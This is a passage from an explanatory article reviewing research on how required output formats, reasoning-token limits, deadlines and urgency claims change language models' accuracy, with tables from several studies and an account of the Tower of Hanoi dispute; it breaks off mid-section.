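Suppose the prompt asks for 1025 modulo 57 and the format allows only digits. The table shows invented probabilities for the first token of the reply.

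| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| To | 80% | 0% |
| First | 10% | 0% |
| 59 | 6% | 60% |
| 56 | 4% | 40% |

The software divides the last two probabilities by 0.10, so 59 is still one and a half times as likely as 56. Before blocking, the model had a 90% chance of opening with an explanation, which might have led it to 56. Blocking prevents the explanation and adds nothing to the calculation.

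The software also checks only one token at a time, so it can allow a valid token that leads to a reply the model would rarely have written. The results can therefore differ from those obtained by generating many unconstrained replies and keeping only the valid ones.

According to Anthropic's *define tools*, the API writes the start of Claude's reply when a function call is forced, so the model gives no explanation before the call, even if the prompt asks for one.

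### Reasoning before the answer, or after it

These two replies contain the same fields in a different order:

- {"reasoning": "17 × 57 = 969 and 1025 − 969 = 56", "answer": 56}
- {"answer": 59, "reasoning": "57 goes into 1025 seventeen times, leaving 59"}

In the first reply, the model has already written 969 and 56 when it reaches the answer field, so it only has to copy the result. In the second, it has to produce the number without any written working, just as it would for a bare answer. It can then use the reasoning field only to justify the number it has already written. A developer who sees a reasoning field in both replies could easily assume the model reasoned before answering in both.

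Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after the answer didn't help. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that a prompt designed to structure a model's reasoning stopped working when the model had to state its conclusion first.

Answering first can still be better on some tasks. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes small models that judge statements about an image. Putting the answer before the justification cut the error measure from 0.092 to 0.050 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers wanted to keep the model's reasoning about a false statement from influencing its choice. Written steps may help a model less when it judges an image than when it does arithmetic.

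### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared plain text with three structured formats: JSON, XML and YAML. It tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, using nine versions of each prompt. Scores fell most on Last Letter, a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several words, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN.

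| Model | Plain text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field in every reply to this task. Its score of 1.8% therefore measures how well it solves the puzzle without first writing out its reasoning, and is weak evidence of how much writing JSON itself lowers accuracy.

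On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better. With JSON mode, Gemini's score on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses rose from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented some mistakes in choosing among them.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*, which argues that the prompts were unequal. One of the prompts behind Llama's JSON-mode results contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. The scores in *Let Me Speak Freely?* give this objection some support, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25.2% is an average across prompts, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

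Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with a clearer prompt, an example and a schema that put reasoning first.

| Task | Without constrained decoding | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concludes that constrained decoding improves performance. The evidence for an improvement is weak, since the gain on Last Letter is six questions out of 150. But the test does show that using JSON doesn't have to reduce Llama's score on that puzzle from about 70% to under 10%.

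For GSM8K and Last Letter, Kurt's prompts asked for JSON in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the format but not any effect of requesting it. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, let the unconstrained replies use plain text. Llama-3-8B still did about as well with constrained decoding as without it.

With GPT-4o-mini, however, Castillo found little difference on GSM8K and Last Letter but a larger one on Shuffled Objects, where the model has to follow a series of swaps. It scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. So although Kurt was right about the faulty comparison, results from one well-prompted model on three tasks couldn't show that a required format doesn't lower other models' scores.

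### Ten models and four formats

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the score lost by requesting a format from the score lost by enforcing it. They tested six open models, which anyone can download, and four closed ones on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The format tax is the score in free text minus the score in the required format.

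The table gives the average change across the three reasoning tasks, with thinking off. For Claude and Grok, the last column covers only JSON.

| Model | Free-text score | Change when the prompt requests a format | Change when software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
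| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

A required format lowered every open model's average accuracy. Of 144 comparisons on these models, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. The three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only requested a format. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok did better on the logic puzzles with a required format, perhaps because the template made them work through the clues more systematically.

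For the open models, asking for a format lowered scores more than enforcing it did. Their average score was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Enforcement lowered the score by a further 1.6 points but raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Enforcing the format lowered some scores by much more than the average. On MATH-500 in JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points when the prompt only requested the format and 15.6 with enforcement, while SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8. GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML but only 2.7 when the prompt just requested it. Under XML enforcement, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its mathematics score didn't fall with enforced JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its structured-output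 training had focused on JSON.

Replies in a required format were usually shorter than free-form ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Models were most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. This is a correlation, but it suggests that asking for a format changed how the models reasoned as well as how they presented their answers.

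Lee and colleagues then had the models answer in free text and convert the reply to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Qwen3-32B's average change on mathematics went from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 2. Some two-call scores were up to 8 points higher than free text, so the models may have corrected some answers during the second call, when they saw the original task again.

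Thinking had a similar effect within a single call. With thinking on in both conditions, no open model lost more than 3 points on average on any reasoning task. The prompt still included the format instruction, but the model had finished most of its reasoning before it began the formatted reply.

### GPT-4o-mini with four output modes

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH dataset, in four output modes.

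| Output mode | GPT-4o-mini | Tokens used | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chain of thought | 60% | 752 | 56% |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 | 51% |
| Long JSON instruction | 34% | 852 | 40% |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 | Not reported |

The 9-point gap between free text and JSON mode was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but with only 100 problems, that doesn't rule out a real loss from JSON mode. The other two losses are too large to attribute to chance.

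The long instruction was 1,774 characters. In addition to giving its solution, the model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the role of every known value, describe common mistakes and suggest another way to check the result. Few real applications would need all of this, so 34% is a poor estimate of how much ordinary JSON reduces performance.

Fan also varied the length of the schema. The shortest was {"answer": <number>}, and the next added a reasoning field before the answer. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with the first and 58.7% with the second, about the same as its 56.3% in free text. Both schemas require JSON, so JSON syntax can't explain the difference of more than 40 points between them.

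GPT-4o-mini scored a surprisingly high 53.7% with the answer-only schema. That schema was only an instruction in the prompt, so the model may have written out its working anyway. That would also help explain why it scored so much lower with forced calls, where any working had to go into the call's arguments.

To test whether delaying the format helps, Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then write the JSON in the same reply.

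| Model | Free chain of thought | Long JSON instruction | JSON after free reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

The delayed prompt recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's, and GPT-4o scored higher with it than in free text. But that prompt also required a much simpler JSON object. With a medium-length schema and no delay, Haiku scored 86.0%, GPT-4o 54.3% and GPT-4o-mini 47.1%. A shorter schema alone therefore helped Haiku as much as the delay did. The evidence for delay itself is stronger for GPT-4o-mini, which scored almost 10 points higher with the delayed prompt than with the medium-length schema.

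Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so only models near their limit lose accuracy. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the hard problems both in free text and with the long JSON instruction. But in a later rerun, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% with that instruction, although its other results stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model and keeps the original result. The rerun makes it less certain that strong models can follow the format without losing accuracy.

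Fan's results for Haiku seem to contradict *The Format Tax*, where requesting JSON raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 1 point. In Fan's main test, the long JSON instruction lowered Haiku's score by 36 points. Much of that loss came from a 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of the replies. With the 8,192-token limit that Lee and colleagues used, Haiku lost only about 5 points. Fan's problems were also harder than those in *The Format Tax*, and the schema was much longer.

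### Syntax, instructions and room to reason

Both papers conclude that models do better when they reason before they format, but they explain the remaining drop in performance differently. Lee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the format request in the prompt, while Fan attributes it to doing two tasks at once. Fan didn't test constrained decoding in *Capacity, Not Format*, so the paper can't show how much enforcing the syntax lowers performance.

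Later results conflict on whether enforcing a format lowers accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Only requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across the three models it tested. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format matched. It gave credit only for answers in the expected format, whereas Lee and colleagues also gave credit for right answers in broken formats, which could account for part of the disagreement. The effect of enforcement seems to depend on the model and the format, so an average over several models is a poor guide to any one of them.

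A long instruction lowers the score even without JSON. Fan wrote a version of the long prompt that asked for the same information in prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the short free-text prompt, 53.7% with the long prose prompt and 34.3% with the JSON version. The extra demands therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, and putting the same content into JSON lowered it by another 19.4. GPT-4o-mini never reached the token limit with the JSON version, so truncated replies don't explain the loss.

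Loss of room to reason is the best explanation for the largest drops, such as GPT-4o's 17% with an answer-only schema and the scores below 2% on Last Letter. But token count alone doesn't measure that room. GPT-4o-mini used 100 more tokens with the long JSON instruction than in free text but solved far fewer problems. Tokens spent on difficulty estimates and units add forward passes but may contribute little to the solution.

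When Lee and colleagues requested LaTeX, a markup language for documents, writing quality fell by about 5 to 16 points across five models. Stripping out the markup before grading barely changed the scores, so the drop wasn't simply due to the judge, another language model, marking down the commands. Reasoning before answering didn't close the gap, but writing the text first and converting it afterwards reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7 points.

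## What happens when reasoning is allowed but limited?

A tester can set any limit on a reasoning model's tokens, from none, which gives a bare answer, up to as many as the model uses before it stops by itself. Plotting accuracy against the limit gives a curve, and a single test score is one point on it.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured such a curve for Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. They stopped the model after a set number of reasoning tokens and took its most probable option at that point as its answer.

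| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| Until the model stops | 76.8% |

The first 512 tokens of reasoning add almost 10 points of accuracy, and tokens after 8,192 add almost nothing. The gain depends on reasoning about the question itself. Replacing that reasoning with the same amount from a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points.

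### Cutting a reply off, or asking for a best guess

There are three common ways to limit reasoning. With a hard cut-off, the reply ends at the limit and the evaluator grades whatever the model has written. With a forced early answer, the reasoning also ends at the limit, but the model is then made to answer. With a trained effort setting, such as "low" or "high", the model determines when to stop, and its developer has trained it to write more at higher settings.

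A hard cut-off and a forced answer can give very different scores at the same limit. If a model working out 1025 modulo 57 reaches the limit with only the last subtraction left, it is marked wrong under a hard cut-off because it gave no answer, but it may well be right if it is forced to answer.

In one experiment by Carlon and colleagues, Qwen3-14B finished with a correct answer within 512 tokens in only 18.2% of runs. Forcing the unfinished runs to answer as well raised accuracy to 59.7%. The lower figure applies to software that discards unfinished replies, and the higher one to a system that can interrupt the model and demand an answer. At a limit of zero tokens, forcing an answer gives the bare-answer score, while a hard cut-off gives a score of zero.

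Scoring only the runs still unfinished at a given limit would also be misleading. At 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-14B was still reasoning in 18.7% of its runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate science questions. Those runs are a selected group because they exclude the ones the model had already finished.

### The best model depends on the limit

In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 open models on GSM8K and MATH-500 with a hard cut-off and with a forced answer. For the forced answer, they reserved the last 25 tokens of the budget, inserted "Time's Up!" and the start of an answer sentence, and let the model complete it. This ends the reasoning, unlike a prompt that only claims urgency. The forced answer gave higher scores than the hard cut-off until the limit was large enough for the two methods' scores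 to match.

The next table compares four 32-billion-parameter models on MATH-500. With a limit of 200 tokens, the models were prompted to give a quick answer and then check it. With the larger limit, they were prompted to reason step by step. The larger limit was 8,192 tokens for the three reasoning models and 4,096 for Qwen-2.5.

| Model | 200 tokens | 4,096 or 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (not a reasoning model) | 60.4% | 81.0% |
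| Sky-T1 | 53.6% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 47.4% | 86.0% |
| QwQ | 42.6% | 87.6% |

Of the four models, Qwen-2.5 performed best when limited to 200 tokens but worst when all had ample tokens. Reasoning models write much longer solutions, so they have usually made less progress toward an answer after 200 tokens.

A tight token limit can also make a larger model score lower than a smaller one. With a step-by-step prompt and 150 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 got 48.1% of GSM8K right, while the 14-billion version got 39.0%. Without a tight limit, the larger model scored higher, 94.8% to 91.9%. The smaller model's replies were about 14% shorter, so it was further along when it reached the limit.

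Asking for a quick answer first raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score under a 150-token limit from 39.0% to 82.8%. The model could then revise that answer, which it can't do in a JSON reply that puts the answer first. If it ran out of tokens, it had already given an answer.

The exact crossing points are of little use now, because these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and most of the tests were in mathematics. But a crossing is still likely wherever one model writes more than another before giving its answer.

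### Shorter reasoning is not always better reasoning

When an instruction makes a model use fewer tokens without losing accuracy, the model may be reasoning more efficiently or only stopping sooner. Suppose the model finds the answer after 600 tokens and uses another 400 to check it. An instruction that removes the checking shortens the reasoning by 40%, but the model still needs 600 tokens to find the answer. To detect a real improvement, a tester has to compare the model with and without the instruction after the same number of tokens, say 300.

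Carlon and colleagues tested a prompt that stated a token limit and asked Qwen3-14B to be concise. The prompt shortened the model's reasoning by 12% to 17%. At matched limits, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and between −0.9 and +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Raising the stated limit from 512 tokens to 16,384 increased the median length on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

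Another instruction worked better. It asked the model to reason concisely and prioritise an early, usable answer, without giving a number. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy at 512 tokens rose 3.8 points, from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of runs that had already ended correctly rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But when neither version had finished, the instructed one was still 2.7 points more accurate, so its unfinished reasoning was somewhat more useful. By 2,048 tokens the gain had shrunk to 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

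OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are trained to reason at low, medium or high effort. Carlon and colleagues let them finish at low or medium effort, then compared their answers with those from a high-effort run on the same question after the same number of tokens. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. This comparison favours lower effort because it is made at the point where the lower-effort run stopped. At a fixed 512 tokens, most of the lead came from questions that lower effort had finished and high effort had not. When neither had finished, the differences were small and favoured neither setting consistently, and high effort could be more accurate once it was allowed to finish.

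Early answers can also be too confident. In 21% to 36% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000. The same happened in 0.2% to 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs.

### One long attempt or several short ones

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a reasoning model skips its long chain of thought and goes straight to a written solution. The solution may still contain steps, so this setting falls between a bare answer and full reasoning.

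A model that skips thinking uses fewer tokens per attempt, so it can make more attempts. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, cite Ma and colleagues' work as evidence that models without thinking can eventually match thinking models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when both have the same total token budget. In their own comparison, models without thinking matched thinking models on MATH-500 but trailed them on AIME 2024, and by a wider margin on AIME 2025. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so a user who can't tell which attempt is right would benefit less from the extra attempts.

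### Reasoning cut short by surrounding text

The amount of reasoning can change even when nobody sets a limit. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second question in a chat, or paired with another problem. With this added material, reasoning was up to 74% shorter than when the problem was given alone. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

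| Model | Question alone | After Shakespeare | Second question in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,762) | 57.6% (3,711) | 72.5% (4,476) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,364) | 82.1% (6,939) | 83.8% (4,722) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.6% (10,922) | 88.7% (3,334) |

The drop in a model's reasoning tokens is a poor predictor of its drop in accuracy. Gemini used 74% fewer reasoning tokens in the chat, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. After the Shakespeare passage, gpt-oss-120b used about two-thirds fewer, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. On olympiad mathematics problems, all five models in the study scored 2.5 to 9.8 points lower after the passage. In repeated runs with two of the models, most of the loss was on the medium and hard problems.

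Much of the missing text was the model checking an answer it had already reached. With the Shakespeare passage before each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12.4% sooner, and its reasoning after that answer shrank by 36.1%.

The researchers then took reasoning that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text made the model more likely to stop. A benchmark that presents each question alone may therefore overstate how much a model reasons, and how well it performs, late in a long conversation.

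### When the limit is in seconds

Real deadlines are measured in seconds, and a late answer may be worth nothing. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulates a laboratory in which Claude Haiku 5.5 reads measurements of a sample and accepts or rejects it. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting a sample earns 0, apart from a tiny deduction for handling.

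With a 2.1-second deadline, 98.8% of answers arrived in time when thinking was off and 54.5% when it was on. Thinking added only 0.005 points per decision at that deadline, compared with 0.123 at a 60-second deadline.

In a second experiment, the researchers recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions and checked which would have met each deadline. Thinking-mode answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds gained an average of 0.051 points over rejecting the sample, while later answers gained 0.251. Thinking mode lets the model answer without thinking, and 96.1% of the answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds contained no thinking.

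Reporting accuracy and speed separately can overstate the gain from reasoning under a time limit. Thinking-mode answers gained 0.1605 points on average, and 45.25% were on time. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted gain of 0.073 per decision, but the real gain was 0.023. Some of the gap arose because certain types of decision were both slower and more valuable. Comparing only similar decisions lowered the prediction to 0.047, still about twice the real gain.

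A repeat with 300 decisions also found that late answers were worth more, but it did not reproduce fast mode's lead at 2.1 seconds. The deadline had no detectable effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well without thinking. In a comparison of four Anthropic models, Sonnet without thinking delivered the most at 2.1 seconds, while Opus 5.5 with a paid faster service led from 4 seconds. The decisions were synthetic, so the figures don't show what thinking would be worth in a real laboratory.

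When the limit is a deadline in seconds, results also depend on the equipment and how busy it is. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B ran on a single graphics processor while the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each answer with thinking was generated at about half the speed. Fewer forward passes fit within a 45-second deadline, and the share of these answers that met it fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

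### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1.

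Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to list every move and could use up to 64,000 tokens. Claude was almost always right with 5 discs, but the models' accuracy fell to about zero at around 8 or 9. Near that point, the models also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain complexity.

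*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the test measured how much text a model can output. The next table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

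With 15 discs, the list alone would take about five times the token limit, so no model could pass however well it understood the puzzle. But a list for 8 discs uses only 4% of the limit. Lawsen's first version assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would exhaust the limit at 6 or 7 discs. After commenters objected that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit.

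The revised argument was that models stop on their own. One model's output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. A third objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people over a river. The test marked models wrong for failing to solve it with six or more pairs and a boat for three, although no solution exists in those cases.

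Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles above 12 discs, but kept their conclusion. They replied that with 8 discs, the models usually made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, long before length could matter. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also rejected the program as a substitute for listing the moves, because well-known solutions are probably in the training data and reproducing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps.

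They are right that the token limit can't explain failure at 8 discs. Their wider conclusion is harder to defend, because small slips can add up to the same collapse, as they do with borderline carries in long additions. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of a perfect list is:

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

At 99% per move, that gives 73% for 5 discs, 28% for 7, 8% for 8 and about 0.003% for 10.

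*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking for the first part of a 10-disc solution, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised list would not help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of moves grew, in a pattern that fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

If slips are the problem, catching them should rescue the solution. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system accepted a move only when it had k more votes than any alternative. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of accepting the right move is:

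1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct and an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the system would make a mistake about once in 96 million moves. Meyerson and colleagues report a full solution without an error, and say that fairly small models without a reasoning mode are enough. Outside software split up the task and counted the votes, so the result doesn't show that a model could do the same in one chain of thought.

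Accumulated slips don't explain why models in the original study reasoned less as the puzzles got harder, or why they failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, which is too short for rare slips to matter much. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be scarce in the training data.

Newer models still show sharp drops in accuracy. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Beyond a complexity threshold that varied with the puzzle, accuracy often fell by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that genuine step-by-step reasoning would fail gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests brittle shortcuts. But the formula for accumulated errors, which their paper also gives, predicts an abrupt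 collapse on Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the correct method with occasional slips.

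## Does telling a model it is being timed change its answers?

The commenter who defended 59 as a good quick guess also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the question in five chats. In one, the commenter told Claude that this was a test of its ability to answer instantly, though nobody was timing it. The answer became cruder, closer to "1025 minus a thousand", which would be 25.

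This is one informal result from a handful of chats. The same prompt can produce different replies, so the change may have been chance. The prompt also told Claude both that it had to answer instantly and that someone was testing it. The result is still interesting because 25, unlike GPT-4.1's 59, looks like a hurried person's guess.

### Urgent requests that leave room to reason

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions with and without an urgent sentence, such as "Time is running out! I need your response immediately!!!" The questions came from OpenbookQA (common sense), GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Both prompts let the model reason step by step before answering, and the researchers ran each one five times.

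| Model | Tokens, OpenbookQA | Tokens, GSM8K | Tokens, GPQA | GPQA accuracy, normal → urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.9% | −8.9% | −1.7% | 28.1% → 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8.4% | −4.9% | −7.8% | 33.9% → 34.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −10.4% | −6.5% | −6.7% | 49.0% → 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −20.7% | −11.4% | −8.6% | 48.2% → 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −12.9% | −5.0% | −0.8% | 33.8% → 38.0% |
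| QwQ-32B | −12.3% | −13.7% | −7.5% | 59.5% → 62.4% |

Replies became shorter in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Accuracy on OpenbookQA and GSM8K changed by less than 1 point for every model. On GPQA, three models gained 3 to 4 points, and Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may have led them to reason more efficiently. That explanation fits the DeepSeek model poorly, because it gained 4.1 points although its replies were only 0.8% shorter. The evidence that urgency improves replies is much weaker than the evidence that it shortens them, since four points on GPQA is only about eight of the 198 questions and the paper gives no significance test for this experiment.

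Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models write less because they connect tokens with time or only because "quick" and "brief" appear in similar contexts in their training text. In a separate experiment, they asked the models which of two replies had taken longer to generate. Without hints, the models correctly chose the longer reply 67% to 92% of the time, so they can connect length with time when asked.

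It is not clear whether models under time pressure deliberately write less to save time. In a navigation game, the models had to find a bomb before it exploded, and every token they wrote used up simulated time. Llama-3.3-70B mentioned the urgency in 64% of its reasoning passages but connected writing less with saving time in only 2%. Both Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B did write less per step as the remaining time decreased. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever mentioned time and was brief throughout.

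A vague warning can have more effect than an exact time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that models in simulated negotiations closed more deals when every turn included a reminder that a deadline was approaching than when every turn showed the seconds remaining. The reminder didn't include the time left, so the models must have been responding to its urgent wording. But closing a deal is a choice of strategy, and a model that settles sooner hasn't necessarily become better or worse at reasoning.

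### Four seconds to judge a rule

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether claims about time change a model's single-token answers. It adapted a 2023 experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. One rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's text but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with dirty feet defeats the purpose without breaking the text.

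In the original experiment, some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The people who waited relied more on the text and less on the purpose. On a scale where 1 means that one factor alone decided the verdict, the effect of the text was 0.48 under time pressure and 0.66 after the delay. The effect of the purpose was 0.39 under time pressure and 0.24 after the delay.

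The models received only a sentence after each case, either "Remember: you will only have 4 seconds to answer" or a reminder to reflect for 15 seconds, and had no extra tokens in which to reflect. The researchers analysed 240 runs each of Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, and 228 of GPT-4o. The sentence about time had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Llama. The table shows how often Gemini and Claude judged that the person had broken the rule.

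| Case | Model | Told 4 seconds | Told 15 seconds | Direction in people with more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text broken | Gemini | 54% | 70% | Up |
| Only the text broken | Claude | 89% | 98% | Up |
| Only the purpose broken | Gemini | 46% | 49% (not significant) | Down |
| Only the purpose broken | Claude | 18% | 24% | Down |

Claude's judgments therefore shifted in the same direction as people's when only the text was broken, but in the opposite direction when only the purpose was. If Claude had memorised the published human results, it should have matched people both times. Because of a coding mistake, the models judged eight cases per run in the 15-second condition but only four in the 4-second condition, so the claimed time wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. Nunes and colleagues don't think this affected the results.

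The researchers repeated the experiment with four newer, smaller models and about 10,000 answers from each. This time, the claim affected all four. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave more weight to the rule's purpose when told to reflect, the opposite of the human pattern. These effects were fragile, and for Qwen 3 the claim had a significant effect in only two of six analyses that varied the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or the number that stood for "yes". The rule's text and purpose mattered in every analysis.

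A further experiment varied how much the models reasoned instead of telling them anything about time. The researchers ran five reasoning models at low, medium and high effort, with 60 runs at each level, and three of them showed no significant change. GPT-OSS-120B was more likely to find a violation at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 relied less on the text as effort rose, whereas people relied on it more after a delay. So more reasoning doesn't reliably affect models the way a delay affects people either.

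Nunes and colleagues argue that a model shows a better grasp of rules when it ignores the claimed time, because the claim doesn't change the resources it has. Their argument makes sense if the task is to give the best judgement. But the prompts in the repeat experiment cast the model as a participant in a psychological study, and a model playing that role could reasonably answer as a hurried participant would.

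### Four ways a claim could have an effect

A claim about timing could change an answer in at least four ways:

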